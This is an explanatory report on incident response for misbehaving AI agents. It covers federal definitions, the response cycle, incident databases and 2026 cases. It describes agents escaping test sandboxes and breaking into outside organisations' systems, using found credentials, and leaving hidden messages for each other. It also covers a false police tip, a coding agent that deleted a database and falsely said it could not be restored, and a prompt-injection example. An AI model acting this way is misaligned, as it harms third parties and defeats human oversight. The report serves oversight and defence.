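# What incident response for misbehaving AI agents can borrow from computer security and patient safety

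## What counts as an incident when a deployed AI agent misbehaves?

Incident response means noticing that a system has gone wrong, limiting the damage, removing the cause and telling the people who need to know. Computer security teams have done this for decades. In medicine, hospitals and regulators collect reports of patients who came to harm after a treatment and look for patterns. AI systems now send emails, run code and spend money, and developers and governments are working out how much of that experience applies when one does something nobody asked for.

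### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The software, called scaffolding, carries out any action specified in the model's output and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. This repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

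In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), six national cyber agencies add memory, outside data sources and planning workflows to the list of parts, and note that some agents can start sub-agents. They also say that agents pursue underspecified objectives, such as "minimize downtime for this server". That goal leaves nearly every step to the agent. This freedom makes agents useful, but it also makes it harder to decide later whether a given step was permitted.

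Four parties matter in an incident: the developer, who made the model; the deployer, who put the agent to work; the user, who gives it tasks; and the affected party, who is anyone its actions affect, often someone with no contract with the developer or deployer. For example, if a furniture shop pays a developer to use its model and sets up an agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds, the shop is the deployer and its staff are the users. The affected parties include the customers, the shop's payment processor and any stranger whose address ends up in an outgoing message.

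### Flaws, near-misses and incidents

A flaw is a lasting tendency or weakness in a system that can produce incidents. Suppose the shop's agent tends to look for another way in when a tool fails. This tendency is a flaw even on days when every tool works. Security people would call it a vulnerability only if an attacker could exploit it.

An incident is an event in which the agent's behaviour caused harm or broke a limit that someone had set for it. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but easily could have. For example, the shop has had a near-miss if the refund tool fails, the agent finds somebody else's password, and a member of staff happens to stop the run before the agent uses it. If the run had been stopped five minutes later, the shop would have had an incident. Near-misses are worth reporting because they expose the same flaw an incident would, but before it causes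 harm.

Computer security helps less here than one might expect. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, of Leiden University, found it unclear what counts as a near-miss in that field. They start from an attack that is stopped just in time, and sort such cases by whether a human or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive. These categories would work for agents. A member of staff who steps in is a human intervening actively, and an expired password is presumably a system intervening passively. But starting from an attack would not work, because an agent may misbehave when there is no attack to stop.

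### Who, if anyone, directed the action

Similar damage can have three quite different causes.

An attacker may steer the agent. Suppose a stranger emails the shop to complain about a table and, below the complaint, adds a line in white type on a white background telling the agent to forward the customer list to a certain address. The agent reads the line with the rest of the message and sends the list. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text.

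A user may misuse the agent. For example, an employee might tell it to pose as a rival shop and write to that shop's customers asking for their card details. If the agent does as instructed, the wrongdoing is the employee's. Intruders also misuse agents on a much larger scale. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, describes an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about tools that intruders use to make agents attack many organisations at once. CISA judges that the tools add speed and scale but leave the attackers' methods and targets largely unchanged.

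An agent may also overstep without anyone directing it to. For example, if the refund tool returns an error, the agent might search the shop's shared folders, find an administrator's password for the payment company, log in and issue the refunds from there. The customers may well have been owed the money, but the shop never gave the agent that access.

Officials have only recently separated this last case from the others. At a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*: attacks on an AI system (AI as object) and harm from its misuse or malfunction (AI as subject). An employee's fraud and an agent's unprompted login would both have fallen into the second category. The malfunctions in that category also included hallucinations (confident falsehoods) and sycophancy (flattering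 a user's delusions), which a chatbot can produce even if it has no power to act.

### The federal definitions of October 2026

Five months later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), introduced a narrower term. The agencies write "super intelligence (SI)", the US government's current term, where most others write "AI".

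The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those limits to define the task or to maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. The agencies give prompt injection as an example of an instructed action, so the white-type email is not a control incident. The employee's fraud is not one either, if the employee counts as the operator, but the agent's use of the borrowed password is. An event can be a control incident whether or not it affects an external party.

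A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

The agencies compare this with the established definition of a cybersecurity incident in US law, which covers events that jeopardise, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, as well as violations of law or security policy. A control incident is identified by its source, the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or information, so one event can be both. When the shop's agent logs in to the payment company with a password it had no right to use, the payment company has a cybersecurity incident and the shop has a control incident. If the agent had instead emailed every customer a discount that nobody approved, the shop would have a control incident even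 though no computer was compromised. The agencies' own examples outside the cyber domain include moving machinery, contacting outside parties and making financial transactions, all without authorisation.

The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes imminent danger and imminent threats of violation, but for AI agents the agencies put such cases in a separate near-miss category. A company that copies its old cybersecurity reporting threshold into a new AI policy will therefore count as incidents some cases that the October guide classifies as near misses.

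Outside a laboratory, the word "uninstructed" in the definition is less useful for identifying incidents than it appears. An agent with a goal such as minimising downtime takes hundreds of steps that nobody instructed, and almost all of them are fine. Classifying an action therefore depends mainly on the limits, including the implicit ones, and on the word "significant". If the shop's agent tries the administrator's password and finds that it has expired, one reader will call this a near-miss because the agent didn't get in, while another will call it an incident because trying other people's passwords already breaks an implicit rule. The guide's advice to give agents instructions that spell out the task's scope and restrictions seems meant for prevention, but it would also settle some of these disagreements in advance.

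The word "operator" is awkward too. When a developer tests its own model, the operator and the user are usually the same organisation, but in the shop they may be different. Suppose a customer innocently asks the agent for something the shop has forbidden it to do, and the agent does it. The definition doesn't make clear whether this counts, because the customer is neither the operator nor really an adversarial source, yet the action was not entirely uninstructed.

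In its press release, NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely than the guide does, as significant actions with real-world impacts that fall outside the user's intent. By that wording, the prompt injection would count, but an overstep with no outside effect would not. The guide's wording is safer to use.

The gaps make sense given the intended readers. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers. It followed a summer in which several large developers disclosed that models had got out of test environments and into real organisations' systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). *Securing AI testing environments* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) goes further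 and excludes production environments from its advice. So the definition of a control incident covers agents in use, but much of the practical advice assumes a test environment. A deployer can restrict an agent's permissions, but it cannot easily run the agent on single-use infrastructure, as the guide advises, when the agent's whole job is to work on the shop's live accounts. The warning about agents copying model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) also has little relevance to a shop that never holds them.

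### The response cycle

The October guide arranges ten practices in five stages. It descends from SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to computer incidents. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces the history of SP 800-61 to a 1991 publication. Many security teams still know the cycle in four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues organised the third revision, SP 800-61r3 (2025), around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework instead. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations* lists the framework's six functions as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The October guide combines govern, identify and protect into a single "prepare" stage, keeps the other three and adds a separate stage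 for reporting.

Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation. Practice 1 deals with technical controls. An agent should have access only to what its task needs. It should reach the network through a monitored gateway and, where possible, connect only to addresses on an approved list. Operators should build ways to block or terminate the agent quickly, and write down in advance how they will respond to each type of event. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which security teams normally assume only of intruders. Practice 2 deals with the human side of preparation: criteria for what counts as an incident and how severe it is, drills, outside auditors, and a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents.

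For detection, practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity and practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. It makes sense to treat the monitors separately because they are often AI models too. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying on AI alone for monitoring. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress that leading developers do almost exactly that because there is too much data for people to read.

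To respond to an incident, operators collect, retain and analyse evidence (practice 5), then mitigate and shut down the undesired activity (practice 6). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) highlights tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, and root-cause analysis. Root-cause analysis is a structured inquiry into why an event happened that goes beyond the last mistake before it.

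For recovery, practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. The agencies want executives to hear the risks and then decide whether to pause or restart the agent.

In the **Report** stage, operators coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10). Near-misses also belong in this stage. Hoefer notes that the guide provides channels for sharing them with the three agencies.

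### Where agents strain the cycle

Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued in a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026) that every phase of the traditional incident response cycle needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. He was writing about attacks, and the cycle fits even less well when an agent oversteps its limits without an attacker involved.

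A language model's output usually involves some chance, so the same agent with the same instructions may overstep in one run and behave properly in the next. Engineers normally confirm a software bug by reproducing it, then confirm the repair by checking that they can no longer reproduce it. But suppose the shop's agent goes looking for passwords in one run out of a thousand. Even without a repair, a set of 50 test runs would show no problem about 95% of the time, and it would take roughly 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. "Verify" in practice 7 therefore requires statistical testing, which small deployers are poorly equipped to do.

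One model also serves many deployers. The furniture shop sees a single odd login, but the developer might see the same flaw forty times if it heard from every shop, clinic and bank using the model. Neither can do the other's part, since the developer may not know what tools the shop attached and the shop cannot retrain the model. Affected parties are even further removed from the model. In a readiness checklist, the security training organisation SANS asks companies whether their response plan covers a vendor's internal test breaching their systems, including whom to call and what to request. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

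Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. After an ordinary intrusion, a team can often wipe a machine and restore it from a clean copy. Restoring a backup cannot take back an email that a customer has read, and a payment may be impossible to recover by the time anyone notices it. Stopping the agent also causes harm if the shop's refunds depend on it. Saul (2026) advises teams to work out before any incident what they can isolate without breaking production, and what harm would result from doing nothing.

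A conventional vulnerability usually has a location in the code that a programmer can patch, but an agent may misbehave without any faulty line of code. In the shop's case, the refund tool returned an accurate error message, the payment company's login page accepted a valid password, and the scaffolding carried out the steps that the model produced. Somebody should not have left the password in a shared folder, and the instructions could have been tighter. But the tendency to look for another way in comes from training and is spread across the model's weights, so no one can locate it and delete it.

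## How have developers handled recent agent incidents?

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into third parties' computer systems. Most of the well-documented cases happened while the companies were testing their own models, with no customer involved, but these cases are still the fullest record of what a developer does after learning that an agent has overstepped.

The table separates three delays in the response to an incident: the time until the developer notices it, the time from then until the affected party hears about it, and the time from then until the public does. Critics tend to add these up into one delay, which hides which stage was slow. "Unknown" means that the company reports and press accounts named in this section give no date.

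| Case | Setting | Began | Detected | Affected party told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Testing | 11 July 2026 (agents online from 8 July) | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July | Unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Claude, three organisations | Testing | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached on 30 July | Unknown | 30 July |
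| Claude, a fourth incident | Testing | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September |
| Gemini, three companies | Testing | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 19 September, after a newspaper's questions |
| Claude, false police tip | Testing | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 or 8 October | Police as affected party; White House by 9 October | 9 October |
| Claude, 20 visa applications | Testing | May 2026 (one), August (19) | Unknown | 8 October | State Department as affected party | 9 October |
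| Replit agent, deleted database | Deployment | July 2025 | July 2025, by the user | The user found it | Unknown | July 2025, by the user |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed test environment meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped through a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages, then found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

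Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report that August, a monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. The company had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation.

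OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it found the link, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. But it took eight days to notice, and luck seems to have helped, because the alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own machines that had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Eight days is also an undercount, because the warning signs began in May. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on the package server and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to a cyberattack test and to the agents' improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the package server. The next day investigators found that someone or something had taken administrator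 control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again within minutes of midnight on 8 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time of the rebuild that the message board existed, or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet responders had come across the board more than a week earlier. The tools had worked and people had looked at the results, but the response failed at the next step, deciding how serious the finding was and who else needed to know about it.

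OpenAI handled the software flaw quite differently. It reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of the package server, on 6 July, a day after the investigation opened. Security staff have a routine for handling vulnerabilities, but they apparently had none for agents passing notes to each other.

OpenAI explained that this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it takes several specialist teams. It conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It is now writing a protocol that specifies which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may pause an activity or approve a restart. Automated monitors scan the models' written reasoning and tool use, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. It expects the teams it pages to pause the activity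 if they cannot conclusively dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes.

OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that is the company's own reconstruction. An alert did reach people in June, and they let the test continue. The pausing rule is probably the more important change, because it reverses the default the on-call staff applied then.

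Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the monitoring inadequate and noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt the company gave the agents. OpenAI did not answer a request for comment on this. Hugging Face had published its post-mortem on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's, and included lines of code and evidence from its systems that OpenAI's report lacks. OpenAI did give transcripts to two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published their own analysis the same day as OpenAI's report.

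### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet on 23 July, and stopped all cyberattack tests the same day. By 24 July they had found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems.

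In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The worst incident exposed a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic's staff learned of this only from the July review.

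The company began notifying the three organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing. It was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

In August, while preparing transcripts to share externally with METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, that the internal review had missed. It was in a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, much wider search, over about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then read those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding known incidents is a sensible check on a search that relies on an AI model to do the reading, though four is a small number to check against.

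Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up around the model was more to blame than the model's aims and conduct. In September it described the models' actions as misaligned, though narrow in scope. Claude Mythos 5 still went on the attack after staff had edited a transcript so that the setting was more obviously real. A company that publishes six days after finding an incident will sometimes get the cause wrong. Early warning seems worth that risk, provided the company later corrects its mistakes, as Anthropic did here.

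The changes listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* include an automatic classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also promised more continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on the vendors who build its tests.

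The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, also had trouble with Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access for a similar exercise, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August and no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests. Anthropic published its assessment on 23 October.

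### A false police tip and twenty visa applications

Two other Anthropic cases involved web forms. In a test on 18 July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the contact fields empty. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that these instructions did not rule out forms.

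Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say they were notified on 7 October, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the same date, but Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Until then the police did not know anything had happened, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the message in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

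The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) described this as criticism of how long Anthropic took to report the incident, leaving out detection. Anthropic replied that it had shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. That review accounts for only nine or ten days of the delay, and Anthropic did not know about the incident during the other 72. A strict deadline for notifying victims would have saved little more than a week here, whereas better monitoring could have saved more than two months.

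Even so, it isn't obvious why the police had to wait for the review. They needed only the date and the web address to find the message and set it aside. If the spam filter had let it through, detectives could have been looking for an invented witness while Anthropic finished its analysis.

The visa case is less complete. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a State Department official's account, first reported by Axios, that one of Anthropic's testing models submitted a visa application through a public form in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. According to the account, the department had processed none of the applications, and its systems were not compromised. The August applications are more awkward for Anthropic because the July review had already made unwanted internet activity a known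 problem. Presumably the company was worried about break-ins, and filling in a public form does not look like one.

Anthropic published both cases on 9 October without naming the organisations. It explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that names could expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems and that the organisations had asked for anonymity. The police and a State Department official then identified their own cases, so the public learned the details mainly from the affected parties. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa case also prompted the first action of a White House AI task force, which declared the reporting of such incidents mandatory.

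Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in the October report to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. It rated these cases as much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said they had minimal real-world impact. It nevertheless turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said that new tools blocked all the described cases in tests, but this is a weak test because the company already knew about those cases when it built the tools. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for credible, independent third-party verification.

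### Who noticed, and whom they could call

Hugging Face is the only victim in these testing cases known to have noticed the intrusion on its own, and it did so before OpenAI. In the other cases, the developer or an outside tester found the incident and told victims who had suspected nothing. Ordinary security practice relies heavily on victims and outside researchers to report incidents. That reliance will work badly for agents if most victims are like the Philadelphia police, whose only trace of the incident was one message in a spam folder, with blank contact fields and nothing to connect it to an AI company.

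Public disclosure has helped developers find incidents more than one might expect. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had published, and within three days it had found incidents up to three months old. It then urged other developers to search too. This process depends on companies disclosing their incidents. During a security test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed credentials to get into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny relays a report in The Verge that Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says in its defence that the model stopped each time. Stopping limits the damage, but without disclosure the three companies may not learn that their passwords were guessable, and other developers have less reason to check their own logs.

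The developers often lacked a good contact too. OpenAI and Hugging Face already did business together, and they matched their evidence on the day OpenAI's responders found it. Anthropic had no relationship with the three organisations it wrote to, and after three days it still had not reached one of them. Agents have also strayed into government systems, where the developers did have someone to contact. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's agents have also broken into websites run by the Australian government. Fortune noted that in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour.

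Most of the changes developers promised concern containment and monitoring. That is reasonable, because detection took far longer than notification in every case where both dates are known. Their promises about notifying outsiders are vaguer. OpenAI set 30-minute targets for its internal alerts, but its planned protocol provides for telling affected parties only "where appropriate".

### From testing to ordinary use

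Incidents among paying customers are less well documented, and the best-known one went quite differently. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent sold by Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. Lemkin noticed the deletion and posted about it publicly. The agent had also wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly within days, called the deletion unacceptable, and said Replit had started to separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

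Furze describes a smaller incident in *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been given what looked like a simple task. It went to extreme lengths to finish the task, exploited some of Furze's own security lapses and overstepped clear boundaries. Furze accepts most of the blame and expects such accidents to become more common.

Both cases were easy to detect because the person giving the instructions also suffered the consequences. When the furniture shop's agent emails a stranger or logs in to a supplier's account, the consequences fall on someone else. The shop may see only a completed task, as Anthropic did for 72 days with the police tip.

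How far the testing cases apply to ordinary use is disputed. Anthropic considers the misbehaviour in its four break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to conduct a cyberattack. Both Anthropic and OpenAI stress that the models in their break-ins ran without the safeguards that customers get. This is a good reason not to estimate the rate of break-ins among customers from the rate in tests, but it is less persuasive for the milder cases. The police tip came from a browsing task that involved no attack. In another case from the October report, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project that an analyst at any company might assign, and the model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

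Detection is probably harder for deployers than the testing cases suggest. Anthropic held the records of its own tests and could search 481 million transcripts once it knew what to look for. A deployer such as a shop may keep only partial logs for a few weeks, and the developer may not be allowed to read them. OpenAI had staff on call and monitoring tools that raised alerts in June and early July, but it did not connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July.

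## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Most of what outsiders know about misbehaving agents comes from journalists, victims who spoke up, and companies that chose to publish. Several groups collect these accounts in public databases, where a developer or deployer can check whether a failure has happened before. The databases differ greatly in size, mainly because they count different things.

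| Collection | Where entries come from | Who decides | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions of news stories and documents | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1,697 (September 2026) |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Language models | Over 14,000 entries (June 2026) |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources and submissions | Human editors | Unknown |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | Unknown | Unknown | 30 incidents (October 2026) |
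| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | A curator and a second reviewer | 487 records (September 2026) |
| METR's list | METR's tests, public documents, companies | METR | 44 incidents |

"Unknown" means that none of the works named in this section gives the detail.

### How an event becomes an entry

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which started in 2020. Its founders modeled it partly on CVE, the public numbered list of software vulnerabilities (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other document. Editors then decide whether it describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in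 much the same way without the AI. They group all reports of the same event under one incident number.

The editors do not investigate whether an allegation is true. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a vulnerability with no victim is normally an "issue" rather than an incident, and an error that stays inside testing is normally neither. By these rules, the break-in at Hugging Face qualifies as an incident because the agents got out of the test and harmed another company. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in May probably would not have qualified by itself.

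In late September 2026, the newest incident on the AIID's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1,697. The database probably holds slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. Most of the newest entries did not involve agents. They included reports of a police officer who tracked a woman with licence-plate readers, a medical note-taking tool that falsely recorded drug use, and a man arrested over fake sexual images. Editors apply the "AI agent systems" tag only if there is evidence that the system carried out consequential, multi-step actions, whatever its maker calls it.

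The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, compiles its incident database with software instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which a commercial service, Event Registry, first groups news articles about the same event. One language model then discards irrelevant events. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. A third model writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. The page gives the number of new entries per day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

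The size of the OECD's monitor is also uncertain. Globaia, which publishes its own sample of AI failures, says the monitor has over 14,000 entries. But Globaia also says the AIID has over 5,000, which must be a count of reports, not incidents, so its OECD figure may not count separate events either.

The April 2026 entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* is typical. According to its summary, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and wiped the database of a rental-management platform, which was down for 30 hours. The summary describes the event and the harm but does not explain how the agent could reach the backups, which another company would most need to know.

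The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository has a wider scope, covering controversies as well as incidents, and its editors accept public submissions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". The other collections also require events to be public in practice, but they don't include this in their definitions.

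The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database covers only AI agents. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files and databases, intrusions, unauthorised payments and agents that interfered with shutdown controls.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The most detailed collection on agents is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, press reports and other incident databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needed a source that the team had retrieved and a word-for-word quotation supporting it. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve any support.

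One curator made or settled the first labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels visible. This can catch slips, but it doesn't show that two people working separately would have agreed, so the authors report no agreement score. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry contains.

Kumar and colleagues separate realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where somebody showed that harm was possible. The deletion of the Replit customer's database is realised harm. When researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, the team classed it as demonstrated, because nobody had documented harm to a customer. The two kinds of event come to light in very different ways:

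| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative system, such as one built on a language model, itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That share depends on who publishes, so it doesn't mean that a misbehaving agent has a one-in-four chance of hurting someone. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Leaving that site out raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

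The figures on autonomy are easy to misread in a similar way. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. However, the records on autonomous systems include far more events from the field and fewer laboratory demonstrations. When the authors gave every level of autonomy the same mix of sources, using the whole catalogue, the shares ranged from 34% to 45%, with no steady rise as autonomy increased.

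The 92 safety failures are the most relevant to incidents in which nobody directed the agent. According to the paper's breakdowns, 44 of them involve physical machines with no generative AI, and in another 10 the AI did not take the harmful action itself. That leaves 38 cases in which a generative agent acted without an adversary, and harm occurred in 34 of them. This is a small sample for any claim about how such agents fail.

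Kumar and colleagues then compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for agents. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might give an agent with 62 attacks, making 1,054 cases. Every case is a prompt injection hidden in the material that a tool returns. Kumar and colleagues matched the cases to three of the registry's twelve categories of system: 434 to workplace assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. This matching involves judgement, because the benchmark runs in a generic set-up.

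All 1,054 InjecAgent test cases involve an attacker, while none of the registry's 92 safety failures do. An agent could pass every test and still delete a customer's database while trying to be helpful. This isn't a flaw in InjecAgent, which was designed to test injection, but a buyer should not take a high score as evidence that an agent stays within its limits when nobody is attacking it.

### METR's list and the limits of access

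METR had more access than most outsiders when it prepared its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

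Only two of the 44 incidents came from companies sharing them privately. METR found 18 in its own tests of the models, choosing the most interesting from a larger number of cheating attempts. The other 24 were already public, 21 in Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany a new model) and three in an OpenAI blog post. Ranking the developers by this list would put Anthropic last, largely because it published more than the others.

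METR judged that 25 cases combined overreach with deception, and that in five the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that erased its logs would be much less likely to end up on the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never caught.

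### Incidents that never reach a list

Developers know of far more cases than the public does. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had acted problematically, many of them not yet public. Some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, some were failed attempts, and most had caused no known external harm, so the difference between that total and 487 is not a count of hidden incidents. But if there were 20,000 episodes and only one in a hundred met a database's criteria, they would add 200 entries, several times the 38 unprompted failures in the registry.

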